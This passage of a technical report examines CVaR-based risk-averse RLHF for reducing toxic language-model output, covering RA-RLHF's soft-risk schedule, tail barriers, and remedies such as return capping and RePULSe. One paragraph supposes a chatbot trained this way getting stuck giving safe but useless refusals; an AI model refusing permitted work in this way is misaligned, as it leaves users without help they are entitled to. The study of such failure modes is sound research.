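Computing the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch before discarding any outputs would keep all three weights in the example negative. This isn't the exact CVaR gradient either, since it also discourages the −1, but in this example it never rewards the best of the bad outputs. The same choice arises when a developer adds a CVaR filter to GRPO, a newer algorithm without a critic. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, GRPO's advantage is the return minus a mean, divided by a standard deviation, so it matters whether the mean covers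 all the completions or only the worst ones.

### A critic that sees only failures

RA-RLHF trains the value head only on the kept rollouts. The value head therefore learns to estimate the average return of rollouts that scored badly, which can be much lower than the average return of all rollouts from the same starting point.

A model might continue an opening harmlessly 90% of the time, for a score of 3, and with a slur 10% of the time, for a score of −3. A critic trained on all the rollouts predicts 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 just before the slur. The token that begins the slur lowers the expected score from 2.4 to −3, so its advantage is −5.4, and PPO strongly discourages it. If the critic is instead trained to convergence only on the failures, every rollout it trains on from that point ends in a slur. It therefore predicts −3 before the slur begins, and the same token has an advantage of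 zero.

In ordinary policy gradient, a poor critic makes training noisier but need not bias it, because the baseline's contribution averages out over all completions. When training uses only the worst-scoring completions, that contribution no longer averages out, so the baseline changes which outputs training discourages.

The actual critic will be somewhere between these extremes. It trains on full batches at first, so it begins with ordinary estimates, and PPO's clipped value loss limits how far its predictions can move in one update. While the critic still overestimates the returns of the kept rollouts, their advantages are mostly negative, which is closer to what the CVaR gradient prescribes. But whitening then subtracts the mean, which removes most of this benefit. The value head also shares its network with the policy, so the critic's errors on bad text change the parameters that produce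 the model's output.

The controller for β is restricted to the same rollouts and may therefore set β too low, as the previous section explained. An average over 26 rollouts is also about 2.2 times as noisy as one over 128, if both groups vary equally. However, the controller's small step size limits how far these errors can move β. Chaudhary and colleagues list a step size of 0.0128 for their experiments, compared with the usual 0.1, so β can change by at most 0.26% per iteration. Starting from 0.2, it stays between about 0.10 and 0.42 over 288 iterations, however wrong the estimate of drift is.

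### Noise in the estimated quantile

The true quantile is defined over all the outputs the model could produce, but the algorithm uses only one batch. A batch may by chance contain unusually many or few bad rollouts, and then its 26 lowest-scoring rollouts don't correspond to the worst 20% of the model's outputs.

For continuous scores, the size of this error doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. If *k* of *N* rollouts are kept, the share of all possible outputs that score below the highest of them averages *k*/(*N* + 1), and its spread follows from *k* and *N* alone. For batches of 128:

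| Risk level α | Rollouts kept | Share of all outputs below the threshold (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52 | 40.3% ± 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 20.2% ± 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 5.4% ± 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.6% ± 1.1 |

At α = 0.2 the estimate is decent. At α = 0.01 the standard deviation is larger than α, and rounding up to two rollouts makes the tail too wide on average. Whitening also works worst at α = 0.01 because, under the simplifications above, it always gives two rollouts with different scores advantages of equal size and opposite sign, so PPO would reinforce the second-worst output of every batch.

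The estimated gradient is noisy because it averages over only α*N* rollouts. It is also biased, but Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*N*, so quadrupling the batch size halves the bound on the bias. Their proof that training converges to a local optimum requires the bias to approach zero, so batches must keep growing, though they can grow slowly. RA-RLHF uses a fixed batch size, so the proof would not cover it even if it followed the CVaR gradient exactly.

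Earlier work on CVaR used larger batches and smaller risk levels. The Tetris experiment used 1,000 games per update at α = 0.05, which puts 50 games in the tail. Greenberg and colleagues used batches of 400 episodes. In the maze, where α = 0.05, their tail held 20 episodes. In the driving game, where α = 0.01, it would have held only 4 if they hadn't deliberately sampled more of the dangerous conditions. A tail of 26 rollouts at α = 0.2 is therefore ordinary. But in the GPT-J experiment, memory limits forced Chaudhary and colleagues to use batches of 8. If they kept the α = 0.4 that they used for GPT-2 on the same movie reviews, each update in the last phase used 4 rollouts, and the share below the threshold was 44% ± 16.

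An algorithm can keep a running estimate of the threshold instead of estimating it from scratch in every batch. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) describes a version that does this by stochastic approximation, adjusting the estimate slightly with each new sample. The estimate is steadier because it draws on many past rollouts, but it lags when the model improves quickly. The lag matters less with the Rockafellar–Uryasev form, which works even with a rough threshold.

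## The soft-risk schedule from the mean to the tail

RA-RLHF trains on whole batches at first, then gradually narrows them to the worst fraction α. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted this *soft-risk schedule* from Greenberg and colleagues, who designed it to prevent *blindness to success*, where a learner that trains only on its worst outcomes may never learn from its good ones. In some tasks, this stops its training.

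### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small simulated maze. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points per episode. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. A longer path avoids the zone.

The expected fee on the short path is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, which is less than the points lost to the long path's extra steps, so the short path has the higher average return. But fees follow an exponential distribution, so in the quarter of guard encounters with the highest fees, which make up 5% of all episodes, the fee averages about 76 points. The long path therefore has a much higher CVaR at α = 0.05.

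The standard CVaR policy gradient never learned to take the long path. Each update used only the worst 20 of its 400 episodes. At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long one. The worst 20 included heavily penalized encounters with the guard, so the agent correctly learned to avoid the short path. Because the agent still chose its actions partly at random, the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50% around the 15th batch. But these successful episodes were never among the worst 20, so they didn't influence the agent.

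After about ten batches, the agent usually met no guard and failed to reach the target in all of the worst 20 episodes. Each scored exactly −32, so the gradient was zero. The policy kept changing for a while only because the Adam optimizer carries over part of its earlier updates. By the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes ended at −32, and the final agent never reached the target.

### Tail barriers and the vanishing gradient

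A policy has a *tail barrier* of width β if the worst fraction β of its outcomes all have the same return. In terms of quantiles, *q*ᵤ = *q*_β for every *u* from 0 to β. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) The agent in the maze had a barrier of width 0.9.

If the barrier is wider than α, every rollout in the tail has the same return, which is also the quantile. Each rollout's weight in the CVaR gradient is its return minus the quantile, so all the weights are zero and the gradient provides no learning signal.

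The objective itself is flat here, so the estimator is not at fault. Suppose 40% of episodes fail and score −32, the others score more, and α = 0.3. If a small update lowers the failure rate to 38%, failures still fill the worst 30% of episodes, and CVaR stays at −32. It rises only once the failure rate drops below 30%, which is too far for a small update. Earlier convergence proofs, including the one by Tamar and colleagues, assume that returns vary continuously, which rules out such flat regions.

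A lucky batch could in principle restart the training. Theorem 1 of Greenberg and colleagues limits the chance of this happening within *n* updates, for batches of *N* rollouts and a barrier wider than α:

$$P(\text{escape within } n \text{ updates}) \le n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

Training can escape only if a batch has fewer than α*N* rollouts with the barrier's return, when the average is β*N*. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sample proportion is far from its true value, bounds the probability of such a batch by the exponential term. After any other batch, the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. The next batch then comes from the same distribution, so the bound for *n* updates is *n* times the bound for one.

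The paper's example has α = 0.05, β = 0.25, *N* = 400 and a million updates. A typical batch contains 100 rollouts at the barrier, and an escape requires fewer than 20. The probability of escape is at most e⁻³², or about 10⁻¹⁴, for one batch and about 10⁻⁸ for a million, which the paper gives as below 10⁻⁷. Larger batches make escape less likely, since a large sample is less likely to differ much from the average. The theorem leaves out Adam's momentum, but in the maze momentum wasn't enough to overcome the barrier.

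### The schedule in the maze, driving and server tasks

The remedy is to start with a risk level of 1 and lower it slowly. At update *m* of *M*, Greenberg and colleagues use the level

$$\alpha_m = \max\Big(\alpha,\; 1-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{m}{\rho M}\Big)$$

With the paper's usual ρ = 0.8, the level falls in a straight line for the first 80% of training and then stays at the target α. In the maze runs, which had 250 updates, the level was 0.525 at update 100, putting 210 of the 400 episodes in the tail, and reached 0.05 at update 200. At a level near 1, only a barrier that covers almost every outcome can stop training, and by the time the level is low, the agent should have learned to succeed more often. The constant level at the end gives training a fixed objective to converge on. The paper calls the schedule a heuristic and leaves a version that adapts to the agent's progress for later work.

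Their full method combines the schedule with a sampler that makes dangerous conditions, such as a guard in the maze, more frequent during training. Its results in the maze were far better than those of the standard methods:

| Method | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the average | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Schedule and sampler combined | 2 | −7 |

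Algorithms that learn the whole distribution of returns also ended at −32 on both measures when trained for CVaR, so blindness to success is not limited to policy gradients.

The schedule alone, however, did not solve the maze. It let the long-path episodes influence the agent, but the short path is still the better choice at a risk level near 1, so the agent learned that one. By the time the level was low enough to disfavor the short path, the agent had stopped trying the long one. The sampler alone failed in the same way as the standard CVaR method. The agent learned the long path only when the schedule and the sampler were combined.

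In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leading car made 20 random decisions per episode, each with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake, and α was 0.01. The combined method cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Its agent kept a greater distance and avoided the rare collisions that the agent trained on the average had. The standard CVaR method produced a worse CVaR than training on the average did.

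In a third task, the agent rented servers to handle user requests, whose number doubled without warning about once every 72 simulated hours. The combined method's CVaR cost was 44% lower than that of average-reward training and 17% lower than that of the standard CVaR method. Its average cost was 7% higher than that of average-reward training. The standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running at all times, while the agent trained with the combined method typically kept five and added more when the load rose.

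In both of these tasks, the schedule alone had a worse average and a worse CVaR than the schedule combined with the sampler, so the schedule alone does not explain these gains. This matters for language models because RA-RLHF uses the schedule without the sampler.

### The three phases in RA-RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues express the schedule as the number of rollouts *B*₀ that each iteration keeps from a batch of *B*. They also add a warm-up of *i*₀ iterations before the narrowing begins:

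- **Up to iteration *i*₀:** PPO trains on the whole batch, so *B*₀ = *B*.
- **From *i*₀ to ⌈ρ*M*⌉:** the kept share falls by the same amount in every iteration.
- **From ⌈ρ*M*⌉ to the end:** PPO trains on the worst fraction α, so *B*₀ = ⌈α*B*⌉.

The formula for the narrowing phase, at iteration *i*, is

$$B_0 = \Big\lceil B\cdot\max\big(\alpha,\;1-K(i-i_0)\big)\Big\rceil, \qquad K=\frac{1-\alpha}{\lceil\rho M\rceil-i_0}$$

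For the movie-review task, they set *M* = 194, *i*₀ = 30, ρ = 0.95, α = 0.4 and *B* = 128. The last phase begins at iteration ⌈0.95 × 194⌉ = 185, so *K* = 0.6/155 ≈ 0.00387. At iteration 100 the risk level is 1 − 70 × 0.00387 = 0.729. Since 0.729 × 128 = 93.3, PPO keeps 94 rollouts. The whole run looks like this:

| Iteration | Risk level | Rollouts kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 1 | 128 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 119 |
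| 100 | 0.73 | 94 |
| 150 | 0.54 | 69 |
| 185–194 | 0.4 | 52 |

Only the last ten iterations, about 5% of training, use the target risk level. The risk level averages 0.73 over the whole run, so a model trained "at α = 0.4" spends most of its training on much more than the worst 40% of its outputs. The Jigsaw run reaches its target of 0.2 at iteration 274 of 288. In the original schedule, the target level applied for the last 20% of training, giving the agent more time to adapt.

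The run with the larger GPT-J may not have reached its target risk level, because a 24-hour limit on the server ended training after 70% of the data. If the schedule was set for a full pass through the data and had the same α and ρ, the run stopped at a risk level of roughly 0.56.

### Starting from a model trained on good text

Chaudhary and colleagues complement the schedule by fine-tuning the model on positive or non-toxic text before reinforcement learning. They want training to include cases in which the model turns a difficult prompt into acceptable text, and such cases are more common if the model already tends to produce positive or non-toxic text.

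The choice of starting model still matters later in training. The CVaR gradient doesn't specify what should replace a bad output, so the replacement depends largely on what the model already tends to generate. In the GPT-2 experiments, the fine-tuned starting model is also the reference model, so the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it even when PPO no longer trains on good rollouts.

This fine-tuning alone slightly raised the average score on the worst prompts for movie reviews, from −2.61 to −2.47, and for Jigsaw, from 0.35 to 0.53. It lowered the score for RealToxicityPrompts from 1.66 to 1.15, so reinforcement learning on that dataset started from a more toxic model than plain GPT-2.

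A good starting policy doesn't always help. In the Guarded Maze, Greenberg and colleagues found that starting from an agent trained on average return only encouraged the short path. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, instead keep a policy trained on average return as a permanent part of the agent. In each state, the agent follows either this policy or an adjustable one, with learned probabilities.

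Luo and colleagues tested this on a modified maze in which a random agent's worst returns are again all the same. The policy trained on average return reached the target often enough to remove this flat tail, and the adjustable policy had to take over mainly near the start, where the two paths separate. The test was easy because they supplied the best average-return policy ready-made. In harder tasks, using a pretrained neural network for this part often produced a poor risk-averse policy, so they trained both parts together.

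### Varying the warm-up and the risk level

Chaudhary and colleagues compared four settings on movie reviews, all with ρ = 0.95. They report the average reward on 5,000 test samples and the model's perplexity on fixed text from positive reviews. A lower perplexity means the model predicts that text better.

| Warm-up iterations | Risk level α | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.62 | 47.03 |
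| 30 | 0.4 | 1.57 | 46.34 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 1.74 | 47.50 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 1.76 | 48.61 |

Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the reward by 0.17 and the perplexity by 1.2. Lowering it further to 0.2 raised the reward by only 0.02 and the perplexity by another 1.1. The paper describes a trade-off in which more aggressive risk aversion raises the reward but worsens perplexity. It classes a high ρ as aggressive, but the sweep doesn't vary ρ, and under the paper's formula a higher ρ delays the narrowing, which should make training gentler.

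The run with a one-iteration warm-up scored slightly higher than the run with thirty, 1.62 against 1.57, whereas it should have scored lower if early exposure to good rollouts were crucial. The difference could easily be chance, since the table gives one number per setting with no measure of spread. In the main experiment on the same task, the score on the worst prompts had a standard deviation of 0.51 across three training runs, although an average over all prompts probably varies less.

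Even with a one-iteration warm-up, the batch narrows slowly. PPO keeps 116 of 128 rollouts at iteration 30 and 87 at iteration 100, compared with 128 and 94 for the longer warm-up. This suggests that a long warm-up is unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether a gradual schedule is necessary, because both runs used one.

### Do language models run into tail barriers?

The barrier arises in the maze because the total penalty for steps is capped at 32 points, so many different failures get the same score. Exact ties are rare when the reward is a toxicity classifier's log odds, so an exact barrier is unlikely in Chaudhary and colleagues' experiments.

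Even if one did form, RA-RLHF's gradient would probably not vanish. The kept rollouts would still differ in their KL penalties and in the critic's estimates, and whitening would enlarge those differences, so PPO would keep updating the model without guidance from the toxicity score.

Other reward designs make barriers more plausible. If the reward is the probability that a text is harmless, instead of the log odds, very toxic texts all score close to zero. For example, outputs with log odds of −5 and −8 differ by only about 0.006 in probability. A pass-or-fail reward produces an exact barrier whenever the failure rate is above α.

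A chatbot's refusals could have the same effect. Suppose a reward model gives harmful answers −5, every refusal −1 and good answers 3, and α = 0.2. Training first removes the harmful answers. If 30% of the remaining answers are refusals, they fill the whole tail, and turning a few of them into good answers does not raise CVaR. The chatbot would be stuck giving safe but useless refusals, much like the agent that never leaves the lower part of the maze. A schedule would prevent this only if refusals fell below 20% of answers before the risk level fell below their share. The text-completion tasks that Chaudhary and colleagues used don't test this hypothetical case.

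The small batches used for language models would at least make a narrow barrier easier to escape. With batches of 128 and α = 0.2 from the start, the theorem's upper bound on the chance of escaping a barrier of width 0.4 within the 288 iterations of the Jigsaw run would be about 1%. For a width of 0.3, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, but a direct calculation gives each batch about a 1 in 200 chance of producing a useful update, so at least one would be likely during the run.

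A milder kind of blindness can occur even without ties. Late in training, RA-RLHF discards any rollout in which the model continues a toxic prompt well, because the rollout's score is too high for the tail. The model can still learn from its failures, as Greenberg and colleagues note for tasks without a barrier, but it gets no direct reinforcement for the good continuation. The schedule lets the model learn from such successes before RA-RLHF starts to discard them, which may be a better reason for using it than the vanishing gradient.

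Language models avoid the problem that made the schedule fail in the maze, where the same path could lose the agent nothing or 76 points depending on a guard it couldn't observe. In RLHF, the reward model gives each completion of a given prompt a fixed score, so a completion can't score well on average and badly in the tail. A less toxic completion improves both the average and CVaR, so early training on the average should rarely teach the model something it later has to unlearn.

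Chaudhary and colleagues' training curves show no sign of a stall. After the narrowing began, RA-RLHF's reward gradually rose above that of ordinary RLHF, more clearly for movie reviews than for Jigsaw. But those runs used the schedule, so they can't show what would happen without it.

Liu and colleagues train without a gradual schedule. From the start, they pair each prompt with a risk level drawn at random from a range, and they report performance comparable to that of models each trained for a single level. This is some evidence that language models can learn from the tail without first learning from the mean, but it isn't conclusive, because the higher levels in the range add better outputs throughout training.

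A simple test of the schedule would compare scheduled RA-RLHF with a version that holds α at its target from the first iteration, with everything else the same and over several seeds. Repeating both runs from plain GPT-2 would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the fine-tuned starting model. Chaudhary and colleagues report neither comparison, so the case for the schedule in language models still depends mostly on results from mazes, cars and servers.

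## Discarded rollouts and ways to use them

RA-RLHF generates and scores a full batch of rollouts, then trains only on the lowest-scoring ones. At α = 0.05, it keeps 7 rollouts from a batch of 128. With the GPT-J experiment's batches of 8, it would keep only one, which is 12.5% of the batch and the smallest share it can train on at that size.

The schedule hides most of this waste, because the risk level is well above its target for most of a run. The table shows how many rollouts reach PPO under the settings that Chaudhary and colleagues published, followed by three hypothetical versions of the Jigsaw run:

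| Run | Rollouts generated | Rollouts kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, schedule down to α = 0.4 | 24,832 | about 18,200 | 73% |
| Jigsaw, schedule down to α = 0.2 | 36,864 | about 23,000 | 62% |
| Jigsaw, same schedule down to α = 0.05 | 36,864 | about 20,400 | 55% |
| Jigsaw, α = 0.2 from the first iteration | 36,864 | 7,488 | 20% |
| Jigsaw, α = 0.05 from the first iteration | 36,864 | 2,016 | 5% |

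Under the schedule, a stricter target requires few extra rollouts because only the last 15 of the 288 iterations use it. A developer who trained at α = 0.05 throughout would have to generate about 420,000 rollouts, eleven times as many as the Jigsaw run generated, to keep the same number. According to Greenberg and colleagues, training at level α generally takes 1/α times as many samples as training on the average.

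Discarding a rollout saves some computation, because PPO skips the four passes it would otherwise make over that rollout. But the Jigsaw training set has 36,973 prompts, so the run goes through the data roughly once. For about 14,000 prompts, the only completion written during training had no effect on the model.

### Bad outputs that never appear

Bad outputs also become rarer in the samples as the model improves, and keeping more rollouts would not solve this problem. If the model fails once in 10,000 rollouts, the whole Jigsaw run contains about four failures. If it fails once in a million, the chance of seeing any is under 4%. The tail then fills up with harmless text, because some 26 rollouts always score lowest.

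A simple example shows how much this slows training. Suppose a prompt has one bad completion, which the language model writes with probability *p*, and a single parameter controls *p*. The average policy gradient on that parameter is proportional to *p*, because the bad completion makes up a fraction *p* of the samples. When *p* is small, the effect of a given parameter change on *p* is also proportional to *p*. The probability therefore falls at a rate proportional to *p*², so each tenfold reduction, such as from 1% to 0.1%, takes ten times as many updates as the one before.

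Once *p* is below α, CVaR makes this gradient 1/α times as large as it is for the average reward. At α = 0.2 the bad completion disappears five times as fast, but the rate is still proportional to *p*², so CVaR postpones the slowdown without removing it. (PPO's rescaling and the Adam optimizer change the numbers, and in a real network, training against one slur also makes similar ones less likely.)

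Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems. Mixture policies and return capping use the rollouts that CVaR training discards, while the cross-entropy sampler and a method called RePULSe generate more bad rollouts. Of the four, only RePULSe was tested on language models in its original paper.

### The cross-entropy sampler

Sampling rollouts directly from the worst α fraction would avoid discarding any. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its usual value, as long as the quantile is known accurately. At α = 0.05, this would reduce the variance at least as much as using 20 times as many rollouts.

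The proof is short. For a rollout in the tail, let *h* be its return minus the quantile, times ∇ log π, and let *h* be zero for every other rollout. Ordinary sampling estimates the CVaR gradient by averaging *h*/α over the batch. Sampling from the tail alone estimates the same gradient by averaging *h*. Tail rollouts are 1/α times as common in the second case, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tail}}[h^2] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[h^2] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h/\alpha)^2\big]$$

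The mean square is smaller by a factor of α, and the mean is the same. Since the variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, it shrinks by at least that factor.

No one can draw from the tail directly, because a rollout's return is known only after it ends. The sampler instead changes the conditions under which episodes take place, such as the chance that a guard is present in the maze or that the leading car brakes hard. It uses the *cross-entropy method*, a standard technique for simulating rare events, which repeatedly fits a probability distribution to the worst cases seen so far. With the paper's batches of 400 episodes, one round works as follows:

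1. The program runs 320 episodes under the sampler's current conditions and 80 under the original ones.
2. Each of the 320 episodes gets a weight, the probability of its conditions in the original environment divided by their probability under the sampler. The other 80 get a weight of 1.
3. The program sets a threshold, which is the higher of two quantiles: the α-quantile of returns under the original conditions, and the 20% quantile under the sampler's.
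4. It refits the sampler to the conditions of the episodes below the threshold, using the weights.
5. The CVaR policy gradient updates the agent, again using the weights.

The weights keep the objective unchanged. If the sampler raises the share of episodes with a guard from 20% to 60%, each episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, and each episode without one gets a weight of 0.8/0.4, or 2. The agent sees the guard three times as often, but the weighted averages still estimate those of the original maze.

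The 20% quantile ensures that each refit has enough episodes. The dangerous conditions change as the agent learns, and the 80 reference episodes help keep the sampler from narrowing its range so far that it misses the change. In the maze, the sampler mostly sampled guards with high penalties early on, then gradually returned to the original conditions once the agent avoided the short path and the guard no longer affected it. In the driving game, it sampled turns and emergency brakes more often, and the average return of its training episodes came to match the environment's CVaR at α = 0.01.

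In practice, the gain is smaller than the theorem's 1/α because the fitted distribution only approximates the tail and the paper clips the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for stability. The larger limit is that the sampler controls only some of the causes of a bad episode. Luo and colleagues object that the sampler requires knowledge of and control over the environment, which many applications don't offer.

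That objection is weaker for language models, since developers choose the training prompts and could use a sampler that shifts toward the kinds that currently produce the worst completions. Completions also depend on the model's random choice of tokens, which the prompt sampler would not control. The sampler could therefore find prompts that consistently produce bad completions, but not a slur that appears once in 10,000 completions of an ordinary prompt.

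### Toxic prompts as a fixed substitute

Without the sampler, Chaudhary and colleagues relied on data selection to get enough difficult cases into every training batch. Their RealToxicityPrompts and Jigsaw training sets each contain 30% toxic examples.

This achieves much of what the sampler is meant to achieve. Suppose that 1 prompt in 200 in real traffic is toxic, as in the earlier figure, and that every rollout in the tail comes from a toxic prompt. At α = 0.2, the tail is then the worst two-thirds of the rollouts from toxic prompts. In real traffic, those rollouts would be the worst 0.33%, so a developer who sampled prompts from the traffic would need about 7,800 rollouts per batch to collect 26 of them.

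The same calculation shows that the published α values are a poor guide to deployment. The 30% mix has no correcting weights, so "the worst 20%" refers to the training set, and the matching share of real traffic depends on how many toxic prompts users send. The mix also stays fixed. If the model learned to handle insults but not threats, a sampler could choose more threats, whereas RA-RLHF can only rank what is in the next batch.

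### Mixture policies

Luo and colleagues' mixture policy, introduced in the previous section as a way to address vanishing gradients, also makes use of episodes that would otherwise be discarded. The CVaR gradient uses only the worst episodes of each batch to update the adjustable policy and the probability of following it in each state. The method stores all the episodes and trains the other part of the mixture, the average-return policy, on them.

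Those stored episodes come from current and older versions of the mixture, not from the average-return policy, so the ordinary policy gradient doesn't apply. The paper instead uses implicit Q-learning, which is designed to learn from a fixed dataset. This method estimates the value of each state and each recorded action, then trains the average-return policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving far more weight to those with estimated values above the state's. It doesn't evaluate actions missing from the dataset, so it avoids the common problem of overestimating the value of untried actions.

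Luo and colleagues assume that the agent needs to be cautious only in some states and can otherwise behave like one trained to maximize average return. Their example is a driver on an empty highway, who has no reason to brake. They report that their method learned risk-averse behavior in some simulated robot tasks where the standard CVaR gradient failed to learn any reasonable behavior.

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, tested the mixture on a task where maximizing CVaR and maximizing average return call for different behavior. In their modified moon-landing simulation, touching down on the right earns an average of 70 extra points, but with a standard deviation of 100, so an agent trained on CVaR should land on the left. The mixture learned to land like the average-return agent. This was a hard test for the method, though, because it used a ready-made average-return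 network, and Luo and colleagues had already found that using one often works poorly.

For text generation, the mixture would choose each token from one of two models, which would take roughly twice the compute of running one. It also makes less sense there because a less toxic completion improves both the average and CVaR, so there is no separate cautious behavior to switch to.

### Return capping

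Mead and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which keeps every rollout and lowers any return above a cap *C* to *C* itself. The algorithm then maximizes the ordinary average of the capped returns:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min(Z, C)\big]$$

A success still counts, but an outstanding success counts no more than an adequate one, so good outputs can't offset bad ones without limit.

This objective has the same solution as CVaR if *C* equals the α-quantile of the best policy, meaning the policy with the highest CVaR. Mead and colleagues prove it by splitting the average at the quantile, but it also follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev form. A capped return is the cap minus the shortfall:

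$$\min(Z,C) = C-(C-Z)_+$$

For a fixed threshold *C*, maximizing the average capped return and maximizing the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression are both equivalent to minimizing the average shortfall below *C*. That expression never exceeds a policy's CVaR, and it equals the CVaR when *C* is the policy's own quantile. So if *C* is set to the quantile of the policy with the highest CVaR, every policy that maximizes the average capped return also reaches that CVaR.

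In the running example of ten returns from −3 to 6, with α = 0.3 and the cap at −1, the capped returns are −3, −2 and eight values of −1, with a mean of −1.3. Subtracting this mean gives the two worst outputs weights of −1.7 and −0.7 and the other eight +0.3 each. If the ten returns again belong to ten completions with separate parameters, a small step with these weights changes the completions' probabilities in the same proportions as a small step along the CVaR gradient would.

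The rollouts that capping keeps therefore add little information. With the cap at the current quantile, the capped gradient is the CVaR gradient times α, estimated with a different baseline. Subtracting the mean instead of the quantile reduces the variance by only 18% in this example. If the size of ∇ log π is unrelated to the return, the reduction is at most a fraction α, and this limit is lowest when CVaR discards the most rollouts. Sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance by at least 70% in the same example.

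Capping has clearer advantages inside PPO. The critic trains on good and bad rollouts alike, so it doesn't learn to predict failure, and whitening uses the mean of the whole batch. The output that scores −1 still gets a positive advantage, but not a larger one than any better output gets. A cap set above the current quantile can also prevent vanishing gradients, because returns between a flat tail and the cap still contribute to the gradient.

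The ideal cap depends on the best policy, which training hasn't found yet. Mead and colleagues estimate the cap by moving *C* part of the way toward the current policy's α-quantile after each update, without letting it fall below a minimum. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it can't exceed the best policy's CVaR, which in turn can't exceed the best policy's α-quantile. The CVaR of a policy that does nothing is often a convenient choice.

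They compared capping with the standard CVaR gradient and with a PPO version that trains both policy and critic on the worst fraction α only. That version makes the same selection as the last phase of RA-RLHF, so the comparison bears directly on it:

| Task | Return capping | PPO on the worst fraction only |
|---|---|---|
| Six bets with an 80% chance of winning each (α = 0.2) | Highest CVaR | Lower CVaR |
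| Route planning on roads with random delays (α = 0.05) | Similar CVaR, no failed runs reported | 2 of 8 runs never learned to reach the goal |
| Guarded maze with continuous positions (α = 0.05) | 6 of 6 runs found the safe path | 2 of 6 runs found it |
| Guarded maze on a grid (α = 0.2) | Safe path in about half the steps | Safe path |
| Moon landing (α = 0.2) | Safe landing on the left | Landed on the left, but overcautiously |

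The choice of minimum cap mattered a good deal. In both mazes, setting it to the best policy's quantile, as the theorem calls for, led the agent to the short path past the guard. The theorem identifies the best policy under a given cap but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Lower minimums worked, probably because they made the agent indifferent to the length of the path and left it free to explore. In the moon landing, the do-nothing minimum was too low for consistent results, so the minimum was set to the CVaR of an agent trained on the average, which required 400,000 steps of preliminary training.

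None of these tasks involves text. To try the idea in RLHF, a developer would only have to replace each classifier score *r* in PPO with min(*r*, *C*). One cap for all prompts would correspond to the pooled tail, while the per-prompt objective would need a cap for each prompt. Capping wouldn't help with failures that the model no longer samples, because it only changes the scores of text the model has sampled.

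### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues train a second language model to find the outputs that the first one has nearly stopped producing. Their method, RePULSe (for "reducing the probability of undesirable low-reward sequences"), adds a term to the ordinary policy gradient. Each update moves the model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

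averaged over prompts. The first term raises the average reward. The second lowers the probability of completions drawn from a target distribution σ, which concentrates on bad text:

$$\sigma(y|x) \propto \pi(y|x)\,e^{-\kappa\,r(x,y)}$$

This report uses λ and κ where the paper uses α and β, because α and β already stand for the risk level and the KL coefficient here. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. A larger κ shifts σ further toward the lowest rewards, while the factor π keeps σ on text the model might plausibly write.

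Suppose the model answers a prompt with a slur once in 1,000 times, and the slur gets a reward of −5 while every other completion gets 3. With κ = 1, the target multiplies the slur's odds by e⁸, or about 3,000, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 75%. If the model produces the slur only once in a million times, the same κ raises its probability to just 0.3%. In the one-parameter model from above, each tenfold reduction in the slur's probability takes about equally long as long as the slur makes up most of the target. After that, progress slows again, though from a much lower probability.

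Drawing from σ exactly is impractical, so a second model *q*, the *proposal*, generates candidates. Each candidate gets a weight equal to its unnormalized probability under σ divided by its probability under *q*, and the weights are scaled to sum to 1. If *q* were a copy of π, the slur would still turn up only once in 1,000 candidates, and weighting can't recover text that *q* never generated. The method therefore trains *q* toward σ throughout by minimizing the divergence KL(σ‖*q*), which is large whenever *q* misses some kind of text that σ produces. The reverse divergence, KL(*q*‖σ), can stay small even if *q* has learned only one way to be offensive.

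Each RePULSe step needs one set of samples from π and another from *q*, which roughly doubles the compute per step. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the model as the others.

### What RePULSe achieved

In the two-token experiment described at the beginning, RePULSe was the method that kept lowering the probability of swear words after PPO had stalled. The paper's larger experiments used two small chat models: SmolLM, with 135 million parameters and outputs of up to 20 tokens, and Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters and outputs of up to 100. Both were trained on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary, and general reward models scored their answers. An output counted as bad if it scored below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama, thresholds chosen by inspection so that most text below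 them was egregious.

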